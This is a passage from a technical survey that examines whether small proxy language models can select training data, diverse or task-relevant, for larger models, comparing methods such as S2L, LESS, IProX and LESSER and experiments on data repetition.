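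S2L still worked with shorter trajectories, different numbers of clusters, or a proxy trained on only 100,000 of the examples. When each trajectory had only four losses, recording them close together at any stage of training worked better than spreading them over the whole run. This robustness is convenient for developers, but if a selection rule works about equally well with coarse or partial measurements, its success is weak evidence that the proxy measures redundancy accurately.

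### Balanced sampling as an alternative explanation

Yang and colleagues' main experiments and appendices leave out the most important comparison, which is to cluster examples by the target's own loss trajectories, select data from those clusters, and train the target on it. Without that comparison, their experiments can't establish how much a developer loses by using Pythia-70M, or whether the proxy and target would form similar clusters.

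S2L could beat random selection without any such agreement, because it changes the mix of data. If every source dataset has 100 clusters, sampling equally from the clusters gives each source about the same share of the budget until the small sources run out, whereas random selection gives each source a share proportional to its size. S2L would balance the sources even if it ignored the proxy and assigned the examples within each source to clusters at random.

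The benchmarks cover different kinds of problem, so a model trained on a more even mix of sources may do better on them. Yang and colleagues say that clustering each source separately helped, and they attribute S2L's success partly to the balance between groups. They also found that S2L's selections favoured easier topics, such as pre-algebra over intermediate algebra. A small target model might benefit from that shift whether or not the same problems were redundant for it and the proxy.

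Balancing the sources probably doesn't explain everything. The topic purity of the clusters suggests that the loss trajectories separate different kinds of problem, and drawing evenly from those kinds could help further. But a larger model doesn't need to form the same clusters for this to work, since question format, length and difficulty might be enough to produce useful groups.

Fine-tuning Phi-2 on two more selections of 50,000 examples would largely settle the question. One would be drawn at random in equal numbers from each source, and the other would be chosen by applying S2L to Phi-2's own trajectories. If the proxy's selection beat the balanced random one and matched Phi-2's own, that would be good evidence of selection transfer. Yang and colleagues had already fine-tuned Phi-2 on the full pool, so most of the extra compute would have gone to 12 forward passes to record its losses.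 By the standard estimates, those passes take about a third more compute than the full fine-tuning run, which is feasible for a model of this size.

### Later methods compared with S2L

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, used S2L as a baseline for their method, GRAPE. For S2L, they used Llama-3.2-1B to select data for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B for Qwen2.5-7B. GRAPE starts with several candidate responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the model to be trained assigns the highest probability. On a pool of about a million examples, GRAPE beat the strongest existing selection method, apparently S2L, by 3.9% on average.

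S2L might have lost to GRAPE by just as much if it had used the target's own loss trajectories instead of a small model's. GRAPE does take its measurements with the target, but the two methods also differ in other ways. GRAPE measures how well a response fits the target, not how diverse the data is, and it chooses between responses to the same instruction, whereas S2L chooses between examples from the whole pool.

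In a controlled experiment in their work on GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues found that a model could score up to 13.8 points higher when trained on responses chosen to fit it than when trained on responses from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model they considered. If the best response depends this much on the model being trained, a selection made by one small model is unlikely to be the best for every larger one.

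*Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) also uses a proxy's losses to select data. It records how the loss on each training example changes from one pass to the next, and correlates those changes with the changes in loss on a held-out set of queries. It then trains a large model on the highest-ranked examples. Changes in loss have an advantage over the raw losses S2L uses because a constant gap between the proxy's and target's losses doesn't affect them. But the ranking measures relevance to the queries, not diversity, so good results would not be evidence that redundancy transfers from the proxy to the target.

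### Image classifiers that select for themselves

The comparison missing from the work on S2L exists for image classifiers. In 1994, David Lewis and Jason Catlett used a simple classifier to choose training examples for one that needed more computation. Coleman, Yeh and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks in *Selection via Proxy* (2019), which Yang and colleagues cite as a precursor of S2L.

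Their main target was ResNet164, an image classifier with 164 layers and 1.7 million parameters. The smallest proxy in the comparisons below, ResNet20, has 0.27 million parameters and trains about eight times faster. They trained the proxy on all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 categories instead of 10), used it to choose a subset, and trained ResNet164 on that subset. They then repeated this using ResNet164 itself to choose the subset.

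One of their selection rules, greedy k-centers, selects only for diversity. It repeatedly adds the image whose hidden state is farthest from those of the images already chosen. The table gives ResNet164's error rates with this rule. The figures for random selection come from a separate experiment by Coleman and colleagues with the same target and number of images.

| Images kept | Chosen by ResNet164 | Chosen by ResNet20 | Random |
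|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 29.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the proxy model's selection was almost as good as the target model's own, and both clearly beat random selection.

On CIFAR-100, with 30% of the images, the selection made by the proxy, ResNet20, beat the target's own by more than five points, mainly because the target's selection was much worse than random. The proxy's selection was only slightly better than random, so the gap is mostly evidence that the selection rule failed, not that the proxy chose well.

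Coleman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which most images start without labels and people repeatedly use a model to choose which ones to label next. In these tests, the diversity rule transferred less well than a rule that picks the images the model is least confident about. The table gives ResNet164's error once half the images have labels.

| Selecting model | CIFAR-10, least confidence | CIFAR-10, diversity | CIFAR-100, least confidence | CIFAR-100, diversity |
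|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet164 (the target) | 5.3% | 5.6% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| ResNet56 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 27.8% |
| ResNet20 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| None (random selection) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |

Using a proxy made almost no difference to selection by least confidence, but it weakened selection by the diversity rule. On CIFAR-100, selecting with the target model itself beat random selection by 2.0 points, while selecting with ResNet20 beat it by only 0.8. Using ResNet56, which is half the target's size, lost about a quarter of the 2.0-point gain. The losses were smaller on CIFAR-10 but followed the same pattern.

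A likely reason is that confidence is a single number for each image, while the diversity rule depends on the distances between images, which can differ more between models. In active learning, the proxy also trains only on images that already have labels, so early mistakes can affect later choices. Choosing fine-tuning data is more like the earlier experiment, where the proxy trained on the whole pool, so the active learning figures may understate how well a proxy works for language models.

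Coleman and colleagues also compared the order in which different networks added images under the diversity rule. The orders from networks of different depths correlated about as strongly as those from two training runs of the same network. The repeated runs are a useful baseline, because some of the disagreement between a proxy and a target would also occur between two runs of the target. Without such a baseline, a correlation between two language models' similarity matrices is hard to interpret.

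These networks are tiny by current standards, and the largest size gap in the tables is a factor of about six. Coleman and colleagues also ran experiments on millions of Amazon reviews, but the diversity rule was too slow for datasets of that size, so their results on text cover only selection by uncertainty.

### Pruning web text with hidden states

The size gap is much larger in *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023). *D4* used hidden states from a 125-million-parameter OPT model to prune web pages for pretraining OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, about 54 times as many. The method groups the pages into 11,000 clusters and removes pages whose hidden states nearly match those of another page in the same cluster. It then clusters the remaining pages again and discards those closest to the cluster centres, which are the most typical.

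The largest model was trained on the quarter of the pages that the method kept and compared with a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. It reached the other model's final perplexity in 20% fewer steps, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2% higher. Processing the pages with the proxy took 888 GPU-hours and saved about 4,300 in training. Perplexity got worse on held-out web pages, probably because the method removes the most typical web text, but improved on average on other kinds of text.

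This is the best evidence so far that a small model can identify redundant data worth removing for a much larger one. The saving in training steps also grew with the size of the target model, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. It would probably have shrunk if the small model's clusters were less relevant to larger targets. However, the larger models also trained on far more tokens, and they may have had more to gain from any method that removes repetition. Tirumala and colleagues did not prune with the 6.7-billion-parameter model's own hidden states, which might have saved even more steps.

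Much of the redundancy was also easy to detect. Some clusters consisted of hotel adverts or company listings made from a single template, with only names and addresses changed. A model of almost any size should detect these near-copies. The result is therefore weaker evidence about subtler repetition, such as two differently worded explanations of the same idea.

The proxy's hidden states were also a flawed measure of similarity. Tirumala and colleagues represented each page by the vector for its last token, and found that pages with the same ending tended to cluster together. If thousands of unrelated encyclopedia articles ended with the same email address, the method might treat them as redundant. Pruning still helped, so a proxy's measure of similarity can be quite wrong in places and still be useful overall.

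*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into more interpretable parts, to extract features from Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. It uses these features to choose and order mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, including for larger models and models from other families.

Testing several proxies on a medium-sized model may not identify the best one for a larger model. In one experiment, Tirumala and colleagues replaced OPT-125M with MiniLM, a small encoder trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings. Target models of up to 1.3 billion parameters had lower perplexity when trained on MiniLM's selections, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity when trained on OPT-125M's. A possible explanation is that the method pruned a disproportionate share of long documents when it used encoders of this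 kind. The researchers suspect that long documents ended up in the same clusters because they are unlike the sentence pairs on which the encoders were trained. They trained only one 6.7-billion-parameter model on MiniLM's selection, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

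## Choosing data by gradient similarity with a smaller model

Gradients are more directly connected to redundancy than hidden states or loss trajectories are, so the natural test of a proxy would be to select diverse data with its gradients and train a larger model on that data. Researchers have mostly used a smaller model's gradients to find the training examples that best match a target task instead, usually with LESS, and then trained another model on those examples.

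### How LESS scores an example

Xia and colleagues selected data from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with responses. LESS has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the selecting model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each pass. This trains only LoRA weights, which for Llama-2-7B amount to 2% of the model's size.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that each candidate example would cause, and reduce it to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
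3. Do the same for the gradients of a few target-task examples, and average them within each subtask, such as one language in TyDiQA.
4. Take the cosine similarity between each candidate's update and each subtask's gradient, and add up the results over the four checkpoints.
5. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5% of the pool.

For a candidate z and a target-task example z′, the score is

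Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ)),

where θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i, ηᵢ is the average learning rate during that pass, and Γ is the step that the Adam optimiser would take on z. Because of Adam's rescaling, Γ depends on the training history as well as on z, and LESS takes that history from the warm-up run.

The warm-up matters much more than the adjustment for Adam. When Llama-2-7B selected its own data after a warm-up on the whole pool, it averaged 50.5 on three benchmarks with the adjustment and 49.7 with plain gradients, compared with 46.0 for random selection. With plain gradients and no warm-up, the average was 46.2, and the chat version of the model selected no better. A warm-up on 5% of the pool reached 49.3. G-Vendi also skips the warm-up, which may be acceptable for measuring diversity, but gradients taken without a warm-up were nearly useless here for measuring relevance.

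LESS compares candidates only with the target-task examples (nine of them for TyDiQA), so its scores contain very little information about redundancy among the candidates. If two candidates each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the same target-task example, their similarity to each other can be anything from −0.82 to 1. A proxy could therefore reproduce all of the target model's LESS scores and still be wrong about which candidates repeat each other. Success with LESS is some evidence for a proxy's diversity measurements, but only because gradients that resemble the target model's in one respect are more likely to resemble them in others.

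### Swapping the selecting model

In their main test of transfer, Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to choose data for two other models. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Target model and benchmark | Random 5% | Selected by Llama-2-7B | Selected by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
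| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Llama-2-7B's selections beat random selection in all six rows. Llama-2-13B averaged 0.9 points higher with them than with its own selections, and Mistral averaged about the same with either. Only two of the six differences between selectors are large relative to the variation between runs. Llama-2-13B did better on TyDiQA with Llama-2-7B's selection, while Mistral did better on MMLU with its own.

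These results are encouraging, but the size gaps are small. Llama-2-13B is less than twice the size of the selector, and Mistral-7B is about the same size. The MMLU results are also hard to interpret, because both target models scored higher before any fine-tuning (55.3 and 62.4) than after fine-tuning on any of these selections.

A second experiment covers much larger differences in size between the selecting and target models. Xia and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters to select data for TyDiQA, and trained each target model once.

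| Training data | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 17.1 | 17.4 | 46.4 |
| Random 5% | 27.2 | 14.9 | 52.7 |
| 5% selected by Pythia-14M | 27.2 | 17.7 | 48.7 |
| 5% selected by Pythia-410M | 28.0 | 19.4 | 53.0 |
| 5% selected by Pythia-1B | 30.9 | 32.6 | 51.7 |
| Full pool | 35.5 | 33.2 | 54.0 |

Xia and colleagues find it surprising that Pythia-14M can select data for larger Pythia models even though it cannot answer TyDiQA questions itself. The evidence that it can is thin. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 points higher with Pythia-14M's selection than with a random one, but only 0.3 points higher than with no fine-tuning. The random baseline also looks like an unlucky run, since the 12-billion-parameter model scored far below the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random selection. The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored the same with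 Pythia-14M's selection as with a random one.

Pythia-1B selected much better data for both large Pythia models. But neither large model selected its own data, so the experiment can't show how much a developer loses by using Pythia-1B instead of the target model.

None of the Pythia models was useful for selecting data for Llama-2-7B. The best of them beat random selection by 0.3 points, while Llama-2-7B's own selection beat it by 3.5 points. Pythia-14M's selection was four points worse than random. Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer can be unpredictable, particularly between models with very different capabilities.

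*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* extends this test to five tasks, again with Llama-2-7B as the target and three runs per result. Selecting data with Pythia-160M was often no better than selecting it at random. But SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M matched or beat random selection on all five tasks, and sometimes beat Llama-2-7B's own selection. Both models are about a fiftieth of the target's size and come from a different developer, so neither the size gap nor the change of family can explain why Pythia-160M did badly.

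Pretraining probably matters, but more of it did not reliably help. SmolLM-135M was trained on 600 billion tokens and SmolLM2-135M on 2 trillion, and each was the better selector on some tasks. A developer would struggle to predict which small model will work. Kim and colleagues found that LESS favours the benchmark's answer format, so a proxy could also succeed mainly by detecting that format.

That experiment used the small proxies with a round-robin rule, which takes the best remaining match for each target-task example in turn. The same work also tests a rule that compares candidates with each other and gives less weight to those in crowded regions, but not with the small proxies. That combination would have tested much more directly whether redundancy measured with a small model holds for a larger one.

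GREATS also accounts for redundancy. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scoring a candidate by how well its gradient matches the target task, minus a penalty for overlap with examples already in the batch. Because GREATS uses the gradients of the model being trained, it avoids the problem of transfer from a smaller model to a larger one but doesn't test it.

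### Compressing the target into a proxy

A developer who can't find a good small model to use as a proxy could build one from the target model, as Chen and colleagues do with their method, IProX.

In its first stage, IProX replaces each large weight matrix W with the product of two thinner matrices, A and B. The standard way to do this keeps AB as close as possible to W, but it can disturb the ranking of gradient similarities long before it does much harm to the loss. IProX instead concentrates on errors that affect the data. Let E be the difference between the compressed matrix and the original, h(z) the layer's input on example z, and δ(z) the error signal that reaches the layer from the loss. To first order, compression changes the loss on z by

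e(z) = δ(z)ᵀ E h(z),

and IProX chooses A and B to keep the average of e(z)² small. In a test on a small network, this preserved the ranking of gradient similarities much better than the standard method did, at a similar loss.

Chen and colleagues support this choice with a bound. Let I(z, z′) be the dot product of two examples' gradients for one layer, and Î(z, z′) the same quantity after compression. Then

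E|Î(z, z′) − I(z, z′)| ≤ C √E[e(z)²],

where E[·] and E|·| denote averages over examples and C is a constant that depends on the data. The bound assumes that gradients change smoothly with the weights, that the training data and target task are not too different, and a condition that Chen and colleagues call geometric coherence.

The bound gives a reason to minimise e(z), but it can't be used to certify a particular proxy, because C is unknown and the bound covers the compression of only one layer, whereas errors build up across layers. The bound also depends heavily on its assumptions, because e(z) measures a change in loss rather than in gradients. Suppose the target fits every example perfectly under a squared-error loss. Every gradient is then zero, and so is e(z), however crude the compression. But the compressed model no longer fits the data perfectly, so its gradients are not zero.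 The assumptions have to exclude cases like this one. S2L's theorem has a similar problem, since agreement in losses does not by itself imply agreement in gradients.

In the second stage, IProX trains the proxy to match the target's gradients. The gradients of two separately trained models have no common coordinates, but here A and B can convert the target's gradients into the proxy's smaller space. A second term in the training objective keeps the proxy's output probabilities close to the target's. Both stages together use 1% of the data.

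Chen and colleagues tested IProX with four target models. Each selector chose the top 5% of a pool of about 15,000 examples. The table shows each target model's average score on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA after training on each selection, with the selector's size in brackets.

| Target | Selected by the target | Smaller published model | Most compressed IProX proxy | Least compressed IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
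| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

Each target did better with data it selected itself than with data selected by the smaller published models. This held for all four targets on all three benchmarks, and in all six comparisons when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on two of the targets with influence functions. In the main test, the differences were negligible on MMLU but ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 points on TyDiQA. Any one difference could be luck, since there were no repeated runs, but it is hard to attribute all 18 to luck. Ordinary small models from the same family therefore seem to select data less well than the target itself. How much of the benefit over random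 selection they lose is unclear, because the main comparison leaves out random selection. If random data would have given Llama3.2-3B an average of 47, for example, selecting with the 1-billion-parameter model would have kept very little of that benefit.

The case for IProX over a published model is weaker than it looks, because the IProX proxy is the smaller of the two only for Qwen3-4B. Its lead there is 0.37 points, less than the typical variation between Xia and colleagues' repeated runs on a single benchmark. In the other three rows, the IProX proxy is 1.3 to 2.2 times the size of the published model.

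Most of the benefit also seems to come from the second stage, which the bound does not cover. For Llama3.2-3B, proxies from the first stage alone averaged 46.5 and 45.9 at the two stronger levels of compression, compared with 47.35 for the published model. A proxy that Chen and colleagues made by keeping only some of the target's layers averaged 46.2, so inheriting the target's weights is evidently not enough for a proxy to select data well.

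Chen and colleagues also measured the diversity of the selections for Llama3.2-3B, as the average distance from each selected example to its nearest neighbour. Little other research on gradient-based proxies deals with diversity directly.

| Selector | MMLU | BBH | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 13.91 | 13.29 | 13.13 |
| IProX, least compressed | 14.04 | 15.67 | 15.26 |
| IProX, medium | 14.31 | 15.45 | 16.17 |
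| IProX, most compressed | 16.07 | 15.63 | 15.82 |

The IProX selections are more diverse than the published model's, and Chen and colleagues treat this as part of the reason IProX works. But the table has no row for the target's own selections. If those had distances of about 13, the IProX proxies would be further from the target's behaviour than the published model is.

Greater distances between selected examples may also come from errors in the selector's scores. The examples that best match a task tend to resemble each other, so noisy scores will produce a more scattered set. The results partly fit this explanation. On MMLU and TyDiQA, the most compressed proxy chose examples that were farther apart than the least compressed proxy's but matched the task less well, and the target model scored lower. Noise can't explain everything, since the published model's selections were less diverse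 than IProX's and, in most cases, also matched the task less well.

### Changing the features but not the model

A proxy's selection may train a target well even if the two models rank examples differently. An experiment in *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a useful control because it changes the gradient features while keeping the model the same.

The LESSER method uses only the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns hidden states into word probabilities. For each token, this gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the hidden state. Both are available after a forward pass, so LESSER doesn't need the backward pass, which accounts for most of the computation in a full gradient.

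Zhang and colleagues compared output-layer gradients with full-model gradients on four models and five tasks. They used each kind to rank up to 3,000 candidates by how well their gradients matched those of the target-task examples. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. Adding gradients from the later half of the model's layers to the output-layer gradients raised it only to 0.65, so the ranking of individual examples depends on gradients from throughout the network.

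The final selections differed even more, though LESS also uses a warm-up and the Adam adjustment, and LESSER uses neither. When each method chose 5,000 of about 197,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, the two selections for a given task shared between 214 and 505 examples. Two random selections of that size would share about 127.

Models trained on the two methods' selections nevertheless performed similarly. Across 60 combinations of model, task and budget, their scores differed by an average of 1.3 points, while LESSER and random selection differed by 2.6. The second average is inflated by one combination, in which the models trained on random data scored 28.7 on a mathematics test, against 73.6 for LESSER. Without that case, the average difference from random selection falls to about 1.9. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all the methods were within 1.3 points of each other at the two larger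 budgets, so the two methods were almost certain to agree there.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a deeper similarity by comparing the gradients of whole batches of 128 examples, since a model trains on batches. Comparing the raw gradients would be misleading because two random batches had a median cosine similarity of 0.81, as both contain the average gradient of the pool.

A weak common direction in single examples' gradients can dominate a batch's gradient. Suppose each example's gradient is a common part μ plus an independent deviation. Averaging 128 examples leaves μ unchanged but divides the variance of the deviations by 128. A cosine of 0.81 between the gradients of two random batches then corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.03 between single examples. A cosine of 0.8 between a proxy's batches and a target's would therefore show no more agreement than two random batches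 have.

Zhang and colleagues removed the common part by subtracting an estimate of μ from each batch gradient before taking the cosine. The table compares batches from LESS with batches from each source.

| Source of the other batch | Median centred cosine |
|---|---|
| The same LESS selection | 0.53 |
| LESSER | 0.29 |
| Hidden states | 0.03 |
| Random selection | about 0 |

LESS and LESSER therefore push the model in partly similar directions, even though they choose mostly different examples. The 0.53 figure is a sensible upper reference point because two batches from a single selection also contain different examples.

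If, as in this experiment, two sets of features from one model can rank examples quite differently and still produce similar benchmark scores, then similar scores from a proxy's selection and a target's are weak evidence that the two models agree about individual examples. The centred cosine would be a better test. A researcher could select data once with the proxy and once with the target, then use the target to compute the gradients of both selections, so that all the vectors have the same coordinates.

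Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity with spectral entropy, whose exponential is a Vendi score. Spectral entropy is one of the statistics of a student model's gradients that GRACE uses to choose which teacher model's responses the student should learn from. Across 14 teachers, with 2,048 responses from each, spectral entropies from output-layer gradients and from full gradients had a rank correlation of 0.94. But when Zhang and colleagues used each kind of gradient to pick the 64 most central responses, the two sets shared only about 14, compared with 2 expected by chance.

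A diversity score for a whole dataset can apparently hold even when a change of features changes the ranking of individual examples. NovelSum behaved similarly when researchers computed it with different models' hidden states. But the GRACE comparison involves only 14 datasets and one student model, so it doesn't show that the scores would hold for a model of a different size.

### Why a proxy can select better data than the target

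In several of these experiments, the target did better when trained on a proxy's selection than on its own. This happened with Llama-2-13B on TyDiQA, with the least compressed IProX proxies for three of the four targets, and with some of the small proxies in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. Chen and colleagues describe this as smaller models finding data that generalises better, but there are other explanations less favourable to the smaller models.

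Some of these wins are probably luck, especially where there was only one run. The selection rule is also imperfect, because LESS tries to reduce the loss on the target-task examples, and Xia and colleagues note that a lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy. *A Critical Look* compares Llama-2-7B trained on the 500 examples closest to the target task, as measured either by a small embedding model or by LESS. The embedding model's choices led to a much higher loss on the target-task examples but better performance on four of the five tasks. The target model's exact scores are therefore not the best possible scores, and a proxy's errors can improve the results or worsen them.

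Redundancy may also partly explain the proxy's lead. An accurate relevance score can fill the selection with near-copies of the best match, while a noisier score will miss some of the copies and leave room for other examples. A proxy could therefore beat the target because it measures similarity less accurately. *A Critical Look* found that LESS's rule of taking the top scores consistently did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks, possibly because it selected examples close to only a few of the target-task examples. Researchers could test whether redundancy matters by removing near-duplicates from both selections before training and checking whether the proxy keeps its lead.

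Small models do not generally select data better than the target model does. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the smaller published models always selected worse than the target. The proxies that selected better were versions of the target itself, most with well over half its parameters.

### Whether selection repays its cost

Without a proxy, LESS computes the target model's gradient for every candidate at four checkpoints, which takes about as much compute as training on the whole pool four times. The table gives rough estimates of compute for a target trained for four passes, where 1 is the compute needed to train it once on the whole pool. The estimates assume that selected examples are of average length and that computing a gradient takes as much compute as a training step.

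| Method | Selection, including warm-up | Final training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the whole pool | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LESS with the target, keep 5% | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| LESS with a proxy a tenth of the size, keep 5% | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| LESSER with the target, keep 5% | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Random 5% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For a single task, running LESS with the target model takes more compute than training the target on all the data. A proxy a tenth of the target's size reduces the total by about 85%, but LESSER saves about as much using the target's own output layer. A developer can therefore approximate either the model or the gradient for roughly the same compute. A direct comparison would be valuable, since LESSER removes the problem of transfer between models.

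In the table, random selection still uses the least compute, and the compute saved could be used to train on more data. Yin and Rush accounted for this by comparing methods at equal total compute, using a 7-billion-parameter model to select data for LESS. When the target had 7 or 13 billion parameters, simple word matching and a small embedding model were more efficient than LESS. LESS became worthwhile only with a 70-billion-parameter target.

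This is why they advise using a target about ten times the size of the selector. The advice is approximate because their targets were about one, two and ten times the selector's size, so the break-even point could be well below ten. It may also differ for much smaller selectors, which use less compute but may choose worse data. Reusing the gradients for several tasks makes LESS more efficient, but with a 7-billion-parameter selector and target, it became the more efficient choice only at about 20 tasks. LESS was consistently the best method they tested when only the compute for the final training run was counted.

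The benefits also depend on the data. *A Critical Look* found that random selection often matched or beat targeted methods as the budget grew to 10,000 examples. It also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an upper bound on the advantage of selection shrinks as the selected set grows. On another data pool, embeddings and hidden states matched or beat LESS on the benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues found that smaller models could also select data using hidden states, but less well than larger ones.

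A developer can also use both models together. STAFF, another method in the survey by Schmidt and colleagues, first scores every example by the length of its gradient on a small model and groups examples with similar scores. It then computes the same scores with the target model on a small sample from each group, and takes more data from groups that the small model scored too low. Gradient length measures how much an example would change the model, not whether it repeats other examples, but the same approach would work for redundancy. A developer could compute the target model's gradients for a few thousand examples, compare their similarities with those from the small model, and stop using the small model if the two sets of similarities disagree.

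### Reinforcement learning and preference data

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. GradAlign selects practice problems for this setting by how well their gradients match those of target problems. Zhang and colleagues replaced its full gradients with output-layer gradients while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The two versions' choices overlapped by 69% in the first round, and the trained models reached the same final accuracy.

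In a second test, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the rewards for half the problems were replaced with coin flips. These problems made up 27.3% of those selected with full gradients and 29.7% of those selected with output-layer gradients, compared with about 50% for random selection. Neither test used a smaller proxy model.

A size gap could cause more trouble in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. GradAlign weights each response by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If all the responses to a problem earn the same reward, the gradient is zero. This happened with almost two-thirds of the candidate problems in the first round. If a proxy solves a hard problem 1% of the time and the target solves it half the time, the proxy has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts, while the target almost certainly gets mixed results. The proxy's gradients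 would then contain no information about many of the problems the target could learn most from.

The experiments with LESS, IProX and LESSER described here don't cover preference data or safety training. Preference data consists of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on such data, uses a gradient proportional to the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which cancels much of what the responses share, such as their topic and format. Similarities between the resulting gradients might reflect content better, but they could also be noisier and vary more between models. In safety training, many of the desired responses are refusals with similar wording, so even a weak proxy might match the target model's similarities without distinguishing between the requests.

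## Retraining models of several sizes on the same data

Developers want to know how much worse a model becomes when some of its training data repeats the rest. Gradients, losses and hidden states are proxies for this, while retraining measures it directly. A researcher trains a small model and a large one on the same datasets, some more repetitive than others, and compares how much the repetition worsens each model. The comparison needs no assumption about which features capture redundancy. But it takes a separate training run for every dataset at every size, so the largest models in the experiments below have only about a billion parameters.

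### Exact copies

In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a small part of the training data raises a model's loss on new text, most of all at an intermediate number of repeats. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a whole corpus up to about four times does almost no harm. The same year, Stella Biderman and colleagues found that small models predict poorly which sequences a larger model will memorise, an early sign that repetition affects models of different sizes differently.

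Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which left the larger ones undertrained. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) scaled the training data with model size, usually at 20 tokens per parameter. It trained six models, ranging from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents used once, and 10% came from a smaller pool of documents used R times. When R was raised, the pool was made smaller to keep its share at 10%.

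Loss on new text peaked at an intermediate R, typically about 3% above the loss without repetition. A likely reason is that a model needs little capacity to memorise a tiny pool, while a large pool repeated a few times is nearly as good as new data. A pool of intermediate size is probably large enough to take up much of the model's capacity and repeated often enough to distort what it learns. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression that uses only some of the relevant variables.

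| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging number of repeats | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Size of the repeated pool at that point | about 50,000 tokens | about 4.5 million tokens |
| Share of compute wasted | 19% | 33% |

The ranking of datasets therefore changes with model size. A dataset with 1,400 repeats would do worse than one with 155 on the smaller model, but better on the larger one. The peaks are broad, so the differences may be small. Training for longer or shorter hardly moved the peak, which suggests that its position depends on the model's size and not on the larger models' longer runs.

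Whether repetition hurts larger models more depends on how one measures the harm. The last row of the table gives the share of each model's compute that repetition wasted, compared with a model that reaches the same loss without repetition. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted for this comparison, the waste of 19% corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.17, and the waste of 33% to a rise of about 0.08. Larger models need more compute for the same reduction in loss, so a smaller rise wastes a larger share of their compute. The curve has three parameters and is fitted to only six training runs.

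The trend in the most damaging number of repeats can't continue for much larger models. In the fitted formula, that number falls to one at about 60 billion parameters, which would mean that a dataset with no repetition does the most damage.

Even a perfect diversity score would rank some of these datasets wrongly. Suppose the gradients of all distinct documents are at right angles to each other. If a tenth of a dataset's n documents come from a pool repeated R times, its Vendi score is n/R^0.1, which is 0.60n at 155 repeats and 0.48n at 1,400. Yet the dataset with 1,400 repeats is better for the 344-million-parameter model. Computing the score with the target model would not help, because exact copies have identical gradients under every model.

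Kazdan and colleagues varied the number of unique documents instead. They drew training data at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents, and trained models in the same range of sizes. Small pools did little harm to the smaller models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. A developer who tested a small pool only on small models would underestimate the loss of a larger model trained on the same pool.

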